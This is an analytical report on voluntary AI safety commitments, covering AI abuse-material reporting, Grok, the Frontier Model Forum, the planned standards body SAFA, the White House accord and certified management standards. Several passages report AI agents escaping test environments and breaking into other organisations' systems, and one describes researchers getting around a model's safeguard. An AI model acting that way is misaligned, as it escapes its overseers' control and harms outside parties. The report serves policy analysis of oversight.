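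The 4,376 real images were already on the web, so finding them did not mean anyone had committed a new offence. If Amazon had ignored its promise and scanned nothing, its count would have been zero, even though its models might have learned from those images.

Amazon still carried out the promise badly. The principles ask companies to report confirmed material, but Amazon reported unconfirmed matches. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes the head of the CyberTipline calling the volume "really an outlier" and asking where the data came from. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not even include the file or its hash, so the police could do nothing with them. Amazon says it has since reduced its false matches and will include more useful information.

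Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. This conclusion fairly corrected the headlines, but it looks too strong given NCMEC's later breakdown of the other reports from 2025.

| Subject of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Abuse material found in training data by companies other than Amazon | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI abuse material | More than 7,000 |
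| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as in chats | More than 3,000 |
| Use of AI unclear | More than 133,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, roughly five times the total for 2024. Some of the increase may also come from better detection, since companies that check uploads find more. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines the second, third and fourth rows into more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse material. Most of those come from the fourth row, where it is less clear what the user wanted the AI to do.

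NCMEC's staff also label the files they receive, and between 2023 and 2025 they classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000 that way. NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of such material. The harm is therefore substantial, although the figure of 1.5 million reports is a very poor measure of it.

### Grok and the limits of comparison

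In January 2026, reports that people could use Grok to sexualise pictures of women and children caused an outcry. X, the social network that offers Grok, said it would stop the chatbot from editing images of people in revealing clothes. It also said it would block users from generating similar images of real people in countries where this is illegal. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) reports that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, welcomed the restrictions but continued its investigation into what had gone wrong.

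Any estimate of how many such images Grok made depends heavily on the method. A researcher who samples public posts will miss images that users kept private, and has to decide which pictures are sexualised and which people look under 18. Software gives limited help with judging age. Metaphysic told Thorn that its age-estimation tools generally performed worse than its tools for detecting sexual content.

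Several signatories had already described safeguards against this kind of misuse. OpenAI told Thorn it used software to recognise minors in pictures and restricted edits to those pictures. Meta said it checked its models' responses before users saw them. Grok might well have caused less harm if xAI had made the same promises and kept them.

But one failure by a company that didn't sign is weak evidence that the agreement works. Companies that signed may already have been more careful, and OpenAI might well have restricted edits to pictures of children without any pledge. Some signatories also had little opportunity to fail in the same way. Anthropic released no image-generating models during the first year, so its clean record on images can't be credited to the principles. Grok is also part of a social network, where failures are more likely to become public than in a private chat.

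NCMEC's figures allow a small comparison of signatories and non-signatories, though only on the quality of their reports, not the amount of harm. NCMEC named 12 companies for which more than half of the reports in 2025 lacked enough information to tell where the offence occurred. The list includes Amazon's AI division and Invoke, which had signed the commitments, and xAI, which had not. This is a little unfair to Amazon, because a picture found on the public web has no user whose location the company could report. Invoke has less of an excuse, since its reports concerned its own users.

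NCMEC saw significant improvements from both Amazon and xAI in early 2026. Both had drawn heavy public criticism by then, and NCMEC notifies companies whose reports consistently lack information. Outside pressure may therefore explain the improvements better than the principles do. The same is probably true of X's restrictions on Grok, although the bad publicity and Ofcom's investigation came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

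### Where blocked users go

Even if every signatory's product became safer, the total harm could grow. People who can't get abuse images from a mainstream chatbot can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and alter on their own computer, or pay for a specialist service. Portnoff and Simpson cite a November 2024 analysis in which the image model most popular with offenders on dark-web abuse forums was an older open-weight model. The IWF has also found subscription sites that let customers generate images of particular children, some based on known abuse victims.

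Whether a company's safeguards reduce the total number of images depends on how many offenders switch to unprotected models, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose offenders make 100,000 attempts a year on a signatory's product and 10% succeed, producing 10,000 images. The company then improves its safeguards so that only 1% succeed. If everyone stays, the total falls to 1,000. But suppose some offenders switch to an unprotected model on which 90% of attempts succeed. If 5% of the attempts move, the total is 5,450, still a large improvement. If half of them move, it is 45,500, more than four times the original number. The total exceeds the original 10,000 once slightly more than 10% of the attempts move.

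The company would report the same 1% success rate in every case. Its count of attempts would also fall as people left, which would look like further progress. Invoke, for example, said that forbidden prompts dropped significantly in its most recent quarter, after it had banned users and made it harder for them to return with new accounts. Some of those users may have given up, and others may have gone elsewhere.

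Displacement is unlikely to be complete, because running a model at home takes some skill and effort, and a determined offender may have been doing so already. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate is perhaps easier to deter, but NCMEC reports that children are using nudify apps for this purpose, and those apps require no skill. The principles will therefore do the most good where companies also make such apps hard to find.

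The signatories' best reply is that their promises go beyond their own models. Google can stop its search engine from directing people to nudify services. Civitai and Invoke both say they block models they know were built to make abuse material. Invoke does so even in the free version of its software, although it says it can't fully control how people use that version. Civitai says it lacks automated technology for testing the many models that people upload, and that limited hardware has held back its attempts to build some.

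Those are real difficulties, especially for small companies. But Thorn found that model-sharing sites and search engines still did not consistently screen models or remove abusive tools from results, and described both as missed opportunities to prevent harm. In April 2025 Civitai was still hosting versions of the older model that offenders preferred, and had not added safeguards to most of them. Someone blocked by OpenAI or Google could have downloaded one of these versions from Civitai, which was also a signatory.

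## The Frontier Model Forum and the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Someone who can't misuse one company's model may turn to another's, so AI developers have a reason to cooperate on safety. The leading ones do so mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In 2026 three of its members began planning a stronger organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to set common rules for testing, incident reports and audits. The Forum has published very little about what its work has achieved, and SAFA does not seem to have launched by early December 2026.

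### What the Forum does

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. xAI is the only major frontier developer outside it, according to the South African news site TechCentral. The Forum's mandates are to develop good practices for the industry, advance the science of AI safety, and help companies and governments share information about risks. It has no regulatory powers. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and it set up a fund of more than $10 million with philanthropic partners for independent safety research.

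In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to tell each other about certain dangers. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three categories, and the table adds hypothetical examples.

| Category | What it covers | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways to defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its training | A jailbreak that works on several chatbots |
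| Threats | Attempts to break into a model or manipulate it | Signs that a hacking group wants to steal a model's weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | A test in which a new model plans a cyberattack unaided |

Competition law complicates this kind of cooperation. Rivals who meet in private to discuss their products may be tempted to coordinate prices or release dates, and regulators may suspect them of it even if they don't. A warning about a new model's hacking capabilities could also reveal how capable the model is and how soon it will go on sale.

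The Forum limits both what members share and what they do with it. The exchange is confidential, and its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum's *Issue Brief* of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses of the shared information. For example, a company may use what it learns to strengthen its filters or design better evaluations, but not to plan a competing product. Outsiders can't check whether the companies respect these limits.

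The categories also mostly cover attacks on models and models' dangerous abilities. They don't fit the 2026 break-ins well, because a supplier's test environment with an open internet connection is not a flaw in any model. The Forum lists autonomy among the capabilities of concern, so members could have shared what their agents did. But the publicly known warnings came from OpenAI's announcement and from notices between the supplier and its customers, and it is unclear whether the Forum's channel played any part.

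### The Forum's claim of success

In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum said that its members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this had "supported firms’ efforts to improve the safety and security" of their models. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. By May the Forum was making a somewhat stronger claim, crediting the exchange with specific improvements at member companies.

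The February update doesn't include the number or dates of the warnings members exchanged. It describes no case in which a company received a warning and fixed a flaw, cites no independent review, and contains nothing about incidents. It is therefore self-reported evidence that members carried out the agreement, and only weak evidence that safeguards became stronger.

Some secrecy about jailbreaks is reasonable, but publishing totals would give attackers almost no help. For example, the Forum could report that members shared 40 jailbreaks in a year, that 25 of them worked on another member's model, and that 20 of those 25 had stopped working a month later (these numbers are hypothetical). An outside reviewer could check such figures without publishing any prompts.

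The Forum plans to try the exchange with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It could run a staggered-adoption study by recording how long each jailbreak keeps working before and after a company joins, and comparing the results with those from companies still waiting to join. The study would include few companies but perhaps many jailbreaks.

The best outside evidence so far, FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, is not very encouraging. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all been in the sharing agreement since 2025, yet publicly known attacks produced many universal jailbreaks on Google's model and none on the other two. Grok, made by xAI, which is not a member, did worst, but one non-member is too few to show that membership helps. The differences among members suggest that companies often know about an attack and still don't stop it, because the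 fix is expensive or other work comes first, and more sharing would not help much with that.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The May brief is useful mainly because it separates three activities that people often run together.

| Activity | When | Who receives the information | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, often before anything has gone wrong | Other developers, researchers, governments | To learn and prevent |
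| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria | Usually a public authority | To let the authority oversee safety |
| Incident response | As soon as someone detects the incident | Mainly the developer's own staff and those affected | To stop the damage and recover |

The Hugging Face breach illustrates the difference between incident response, incident reporting and information sharing. OpenAI was responding when it blocked the test that its agents had been taking. A formal notice to a state agency would have been incident reporting, and a private warning to Anthropic about the agents' route to the internet would have been information sharing. A company can do one of these well and neglect the others. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a legal duty to report doesn't give the authority enough staff to act on what it learns.

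The Forum wants governments to require reports only of clearly defined, serious events. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses and other early warnings, and it argues that taking part in those channels should not trigger a duty to report. It reasons that companies will say less to each other if a candid message can lead to a penalty.

That is a sound concern, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. Under its approach, they would keep most near misses inside a private channel that they control. The public might never hear of a case like the German wiki, which came to light only because outsiders went looking. A better compromise would be to require companies to report near misses confidentially to an independent body, and to protect those that report promptly from penalties. Companies could then speak fairly freely, but they wouldn't control who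 sees the reports.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test the most advanced models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises US brokers. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

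Under the proposal, as TechCentral describes it, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for deception and other risks from agents. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being offered in the United States. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, whether open or closed, but exempt start-ups and academic projects. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry down if necessary.

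The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably within about a day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with the direction but had argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

A dispute that began in June explains some of the enthusiasm. Researchers at Amazon had got around a safeguard on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the US commerce secretary placed that model and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight, and restoring access took two weeks. The company disputed how serious the flaw was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same things. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks, so membership evidently did not guarantee that the flaw would be fixed quietly.

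Hassabis's plan would have replaced that improvised negotiation with published tests before release and an agreed process for handling flaws found later. The government would still have had the power to impose export controls. Hassabis didn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models, and no authority can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

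### How the plan lost its government overseer

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

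Both accounts draw on The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which reported in September that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The details come from unnamed sources, but OpenAI had already confirmed to reporters that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body.

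According to 李, SAFA would have four main functions:

- support testing of models by outsiders before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- define what companies must do to fulfil the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The third function could be especially valuable. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI was left to interpret its own rule. SAFA could write such rules more precisely, though it would need some independence from OpenAI to judge the result credibly.

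The planners had not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself. Some doubted that the government's testing centre had enough resources, but the planners had not settled how to divide the work with it. They had not agreed on a definition of a frontier model either. They expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round and include them later if their models became capable enough. Stan reports that nobody had set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

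Choosing SAFA's leaders and advisers could also create conflicts of interest. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies have approached candidates for chief executive including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. One possible scientific adviser is Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which assesses OpenAI's models. She has the right expertise, but METR might want certification from SAFA while she advised it. Few people understand this kind of testing well, so SAFA may find such conflicts hard to avoid and would need rules for when an adviser must step aside.

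At the end of November, the companies' leaders were still arguing about what the rules should be. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made separate statements within hours of each other. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for common standards, including proof of adequate safeguards before a developer crosses the next capability threshold. SAFA may still launch on schedule, but it has not yet had a chance to affect incidents.

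### Should the industry regulate itself?

Supporters of an industry body can point to the limits of the US government's testing centre. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Hassabis argued that a serious testing body would need top technical staff and a lot of computing power, and that industry would probably have to provide most of the money. The companies also have the models, the engineers and detailed knowledge of what goes wrong. They could write a testing standard in months, while international standards bodies often take years.

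Common rules would also help companies that want to be careful. Altman and Brockman say more cautious developers will be at a disadvantage without such rules. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral promise to pause suggests that this competitive pressure is real.

An organisation that depends on three companies for most of its budget has a conflict of interest. It will find it hard to fail one of their most important models, especially if the company can leave. Hassabis's independent board would reduce that pressure, but SAFA may not adopt it. Government funding doesn't guarantee independence either. The Associated Press reports that officials at the US centre were recently asked to report informally to the White House, and critics worry that the administration could alter or mute their findings. Compulsory fees, long appointments and published results together would probably protect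 testers better than either source of money alone.

The Straits Times quotes Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accusing the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. His objection is valid, even though Cohere would benefit from weaker rivals. Companies that sell access to closed models could, without any bad intent, write tests that assume the developer can add filters or close accounts after release, which a developer that publishes its weights cannot do. Exempting start-ups would protect them only until their models became good enough to compete.

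If SAFA's rules bind only its founders at first, as planned, they can hardly keep rivals out of the market, but they also won't cover Meta, one of the four companies that acknowledged break-ins in 2026. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Because membership is voluntary, SAFA can't do much about his refusal.

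Critics also fear that self-regulation will delay laws. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, warned that companies will solve their own problems if only they take part, while governments will merely look active. 李 reports a similar doubt from someone who had worked with the Forum, who thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations in response to public worry. The White House's instruction to the three companies to agree among themselves first gives this objection some support.

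California is already developing its own standards. On 18 November its governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set minimum standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations include independent testing throughout development and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California has also passed laws to recognise independent verification organisations and register AI auditors. SAFA's certificates could save the state work if both used the same criteria. If SAFA's criteria were weaker, companies might use its certificates to argue that they don't need the state's.

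Amodei, whose company is helping to plan SAFA, now says that only legislation can make everyone comply, because a single company can undermine a voluntary agreement by breaking it. According to Portfolio, the law he outlines would require risk assessments even for unreleased models, audits by the government or licensed firms, and outside evaluators based permanently inside the companies. Regulators could block a model that lacked adequate safety guarantees. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop AI further. He is probably right about compliance, and he has little reason to understate what a voluntary body could do. SAFA's best role may be to write the technical tests while a public authority decides who must take them and what happens to those who fail.

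### What FINRA's record suggests

FINRA has advantages that SAFA would lack. US brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it. It can fine its members and bar individuals from the business. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Wheeler makes a related point about the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, and the Basel committee, which sets international standards for banks. He says their standards worked because countries and banks that ignored them faced real penalties.

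Misconduct persists in the industry FINRA supervises despite these powers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's published disciplinary records to follow US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a regulator's penalty or a customer dispute that ended in a payment. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but many found work at other firms in the industry, often ones that already had more offenders than usual.

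If the 7% of advisers with a record offend at five times the average rate, they account for about 35% of new misconduct, and the other 93% offend at about 0.7 times the average rate. If the regulator replaced the advisers with a record with people typical of the rest, misconduct would fall by about 30%. This assumes that the cause is the adviser and not the firm or its clients, which is doubtful because some firms seem to tolerate misconduct more than others.

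The study shows that a self-regulator with legal backing can leave a serious problem unsolved for years. It doesn't show that FINRA fails, because it has no comparison group of similar advisers without FINRA, and misconduct might have been much more common without the threat of a fine or a ban. SAFA would start with less authority than FINRA, so its founders should not present the FINRA model as proof that self-regulation works.

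FINRA's published records may be the part most worth copying. Because each adviser's history is public, researchers could find repeat offenders and see which firms hired them. An AI body could publish each developer's confirmed incidents, their causes and whether the same failure recurred. The statistics would be less reliable than those on advisers because there are only a handful of frontier developers, but customers and regulators could at least see which companies kept repeating a mistake.

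### The White House accord and the Paris call

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, while SAFA was still a plan. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, single-page document with four layers of protection. Companies promise internal controls that monitor models and keep them from hacking into other systems, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board.

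On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, which Reuters lists.

| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced how they will introduce the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

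The promise to keep models out of other people's systems addresses the failures of 2026 more directly than most frontier safety frameworks do. But each company may choose its own internal standards, so one company's auditor could approve a control that another's would reject. A common standard would make the audits comparable, and SAFA could supply one if it launches in time. The deadline for the board meetings is also not firm, since the White House says only that the companies "will aim to" meet it.

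The government has some means of following up on the accord. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that a new federal task force has a working group on it. Its leader, Jay Clayton, said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies. Breaking a voluntary promise isn't illegal in itself, but a company that falsely told customers it had kept the promise might face a deception case. The task force is also developing ways for companies to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. If these reports cover near misses as well as serious harm, they could become more useful for measuring safety than the accord itself.

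In February 2027 it should be possible to check whether all six companies hired an auditor and set standards. It will take longer to establish whether the controls work, and the auditors will need to know both how many tests each company ran and how many times its agents escaped.

The Paris call for AI safety and security is newer still. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in November, but Google and Meta did not. So far there is evidence only of its adoption. Anyone who later claims the call reduced incidents will have to separate its effect from that of the White House accord, which OpenAI and Anthropic had signed less than two months earlier.

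## ISO/IEC 42001 and other certified management systems

The White House accord lets each AI company write its own internal standards, but there has been an international standard for managing AI since December 2023, when ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The standard is too new to have much of a safety record, but researchers have compared injuries at workplaces with and without older certificates of the same kind. The best American study found a substantial improvement after certification, while a large Danish one found none.

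### What the certificate covers

A management system, in ISO's sense, is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to pursue a goal. ISO 9001 applies the idea to quality and ISO/IEC 27001 to information security. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure, according to DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*, so a company can add it to a system it already runs. The standard requires commitment from leaders, clear responsibilities, a documented process for handling risks, and regular reviews.

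Readynez's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification and Accreditation* explains that a certificate confirms that the organisation has a management system, but does not approve any model as safe for every use. The standard does not set a minimum level of safety for models. An auditor would ask whether a developer had assessed the risk of jailbreaks and followed its own plan for reducing it, so a developer could pass whether its filters failed after 10 minutes or seven hours.

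Good management can still prevent incidents, and some failures in 2026 were of the kind a management system should catch. Neither Anthropic nor its supplier Irregular checked that a test environment was closed, and OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue. Clear rules about who must check a test environment's connections and when staff must stop a run might have helped, if people had followed them.

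### How an audit works

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to banks and wants a certificate. It first chooses the scope, meaning the parts of the organisation and the AI systems the certificate will cover. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says the scope could be a single department. The company could therefore include the chatbot team and leave out the researchers training its next model.

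Within that scope, staff list what could go wrong, such as the chatbot showing one customer's account to another. They estimate how likely and serious each problem is, assess the effects on people outside the company, and choose controls. CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* counts 38 possible controls under nine objectives. The company records its chosen controls in a Statement of Applicability and has to justify leaving out any of the others. One control is a plan for telling users about incidents, which is useful because Ziosi and colleagues found that ISO's general risk-management standards do not explicitly address incident reporting.

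The company then audits itself, and its managers review the results. In the first stage of the external audit, auditors read the documents to see whether the management system is ready for a full audit. In the second, they interview staff and inspect records to see whether people follow it. If the company's rules require two managers to approve each new version of the chatbot, an auditor might ask to see the approvals for the last few versions. A company that passes usually gets a three-year certificate, with a surveillance visit about once a year.

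A certificate is better evidence of implementation than a signed pledge, because an outsider has looked at what the company did. But auditors check only a sample of records, and the company pays them. An AI developer can also release several models between annual audits, so auditors may find that staff fully followed a risk assessment written for a much less capable model.

### Who holds a certificate

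By the spring of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Google's cloud business and Anthropic had announced certificates. Amazon's certificate covered four services in its cloud business, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Microsoft's certificate covered its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant and the related chat product.

Anthropic and Google both later acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations during tests. A certificate evidently doesn't rule out such incidents, but they are weak evidence about the standard unless the certificates covered the tests. A certificate for a cloud service doesn't necessarily cover a supplier's test environment or the people who evaluate unreleased models. To judge a certificate, a customer needs to read its scope and the Statement of Applicability, which companies don't have to publish.

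### NIST's framework and the European standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers much of the same ground as ISO/IEC 42001 but offers no certificate. It groups its advice under four functions: govern (assign responsibilities), map (identify the context and the risks), measure (test and track them) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Companies can adopt as much of the framework as they like, and no auditor checks whether they have followed it. This flexibility suits a small company that can't afford an audit, but it makes a company's claim to follow the framework weak evidence that it does.

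The European standards will have more legal force than ISO/IEC 42001. A harmonised standard is written at the European Commission's request and then listed in the EU's official journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CyberSaint notes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not carry this presumption. BSI, a British standards and certification company, also acknowledges that ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

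The Commission first asked for the harmonised standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In October 2025 they opened public comment on a draft quality management standard, the closest European counterpart to ISO/IEC 42001. The harmonised standards are meant for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU relies mainly on its code of practice, so even if these standards are good, they may do little about models escaping from test environments.

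No widely known study compares AI incidents at organisations that use ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework with incidents at similar organisations that don't. The best available evidence on whether certified management systems work therefore comes from systems that manage other risks.

### Workplace injuries in the United States

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, published in Britain in 1999 and later replaced by ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required an organisation to have certain processes but did not set a maximum number of accidents. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied the effects of OHSAS 18001 at American workplaces between 1995 and 2016.

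The researchers obtained lists of certified sites from certification bodies and matched them with injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. LRQA's *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system* reports that the bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year and that the law requires private employers to respond. The lists contained just over 1,300 certifications, but the study focused on roughly 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. The survey samples different workplaces each year, which probably explains most of the difference.

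Sites that sought certification were already safer. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) reports, from an earlier version of the study, that each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of adopting the standard in the next two years. If the odds fall by the same proportion with each case, a site with three more cases than a similar one had about half its odds of adopting. Comparing certified sites with all the others would therefore have overstated the standard's effectiveness.

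To deal with this, the researchers used propensity score matching, which pairs each certified site with an uncertified one that seemed about equally likely to seek a certificate. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both groups start with an average of 10 cases a year. If the uncertified sites fall to 8.75 and the certified sites to 7, the certified sites have 20% fewer cases than if they had followed the uncertified sites' trend.

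The study's estimate of the actual reduction in injuries and illnesses is also 20%. The estimate is 24% for cases in which the worker had to change jobs or have their duties restricted. These are large reductions for a standard that only prescribes processes, and they are the best evidence that this kind of certificate can prevent harm.

The main weakness is that researchers can match sites only on what they can observe. A new manager who cares about safety may replace a dangerous machine and apply for a certificate in the same year. Replacing the machine would then account for some of the improvement, and she might have done that without the certificate. Bureau Veritas, which sells certificates, wrote that the study "eliminates all doubt" about their value. Later research in Denmark suggests that this claim was premature.

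### Denmark and Spain

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used official accident records from 2010 to 2018 to compare 805 Danish workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 similar workplaces that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was 14% lower two years before certification and 15% lower three years after, so the gap hardly changed. The researchers also found no reduction in reportable accidents overall.

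The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. But if certification had reduced severe accidents by a further 20%, the adopters' risk should have fallen to about 31% below that of the other workplaces, which is outside the 95% confidence interval for the later figure (3% to 25% below).

Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations for the early gap. Safer workplaces may have chosen certification, or workplaces may have become safer while preparing for it. In the second case, the standard would have helped improve safety, even though there was no improvement after certification. A study of AI developers should therefore record both when each company began preparing for its audit and when it was certified.

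The Danish and American results don't directly contradict each other, because the countries and the types of injury differed. Danish employers may also have had less room to improve. Still, the Danish study followed more than twice as many certified workplaces, so the American 20% figure may not apply everywhere.

Selection can also make certification look harmful. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 Spanish companies, 1,898 of which held certificates, in which managers reported their companies' accidents over the previous two years.

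| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and the certified companies' rate was almost 13 times as high. This is probably because certification was more common in dangerous industries, as the study found, where companies may be under more pressure to prove that they take safety seriously. The figures come from a single survey that did not follow companies before and after certification, so they can't measure the standard's effect.

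AI certificates could have a similar problem. The developers with the most capable models may be the first to seek certificates because they face the most questions from customers and governments. Their models are also the most able to break into other people's systems. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues warn that outside pressure can lead companies to adopt a standard mainly for appearances, without using it to make decisions.

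### A quality standard and injuries

ISO 9001 covers the quality of products and services, not worker safety. But *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* argues that some of the practices that cause defects also injure workers. An unmaintained machine, for example, can spoil a product or crush a hand. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies to test whether the standard has safety benefits for workers.

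Companies that adopted the standard were much more likely to survive than the matched companies that did not. Among survivors, the adopters' sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Perhaps the standard prevented mostly minor injuries, or growing companies had more workers who could get hurt.

The matching makes it less likely that the small fall in injuries only reflects better companies choosing the standard. But the difference in survival means the study could understate the benefit. If badly run companies without the standard closed and their poor safety records dropped out of the data, the remaining ones would look safer than the original group. Even so, a standard written for one purpose seems to have had only a small effect on another. ISO/IEC 42001 covers many concerns besides security, including fairness and transparency,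 so a company could improve its management of AI without doing much about agents that escape.

### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

The most impressive figure for any of these certificates is for Cyber Essentials, but it rests on the weakest comparison. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies basic protection against common cyberattacks, such as keeping software up to date and controlling who can access accounts. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones, and that the government could "now prove" the scheme's value. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier official figure of 80% fewer claims.

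The minister's comparison does not separate the scheme's effect from existing differences between organisations that join and those that don't. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%, held a certificate in February 2024. Those organisations had probably thought harder about security than most, and might have had few claims anyway.

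The difference in claim rates between certified and uncertified organisations does not, by itself, show how much certification reduces claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of uncertified organisations make a claim each year and 0.8% of certified ones do, a rate 92% lower. If the certified organisations would have had a rate of 2% without the scheme, it reduced their claims by 60%, and selection accounts for the rest of the difference. If their rate would have been 0.8% anyway, the scheme had no effect on claims, and selection accounts for the whole difference.

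Insurance claims are also an imperfect count of attacks. CyberSmart says many certificates come with insurance, often at no extra charge. Some small organisations may forget they have this cover and never claim, which would make the certified group look safer than it is.

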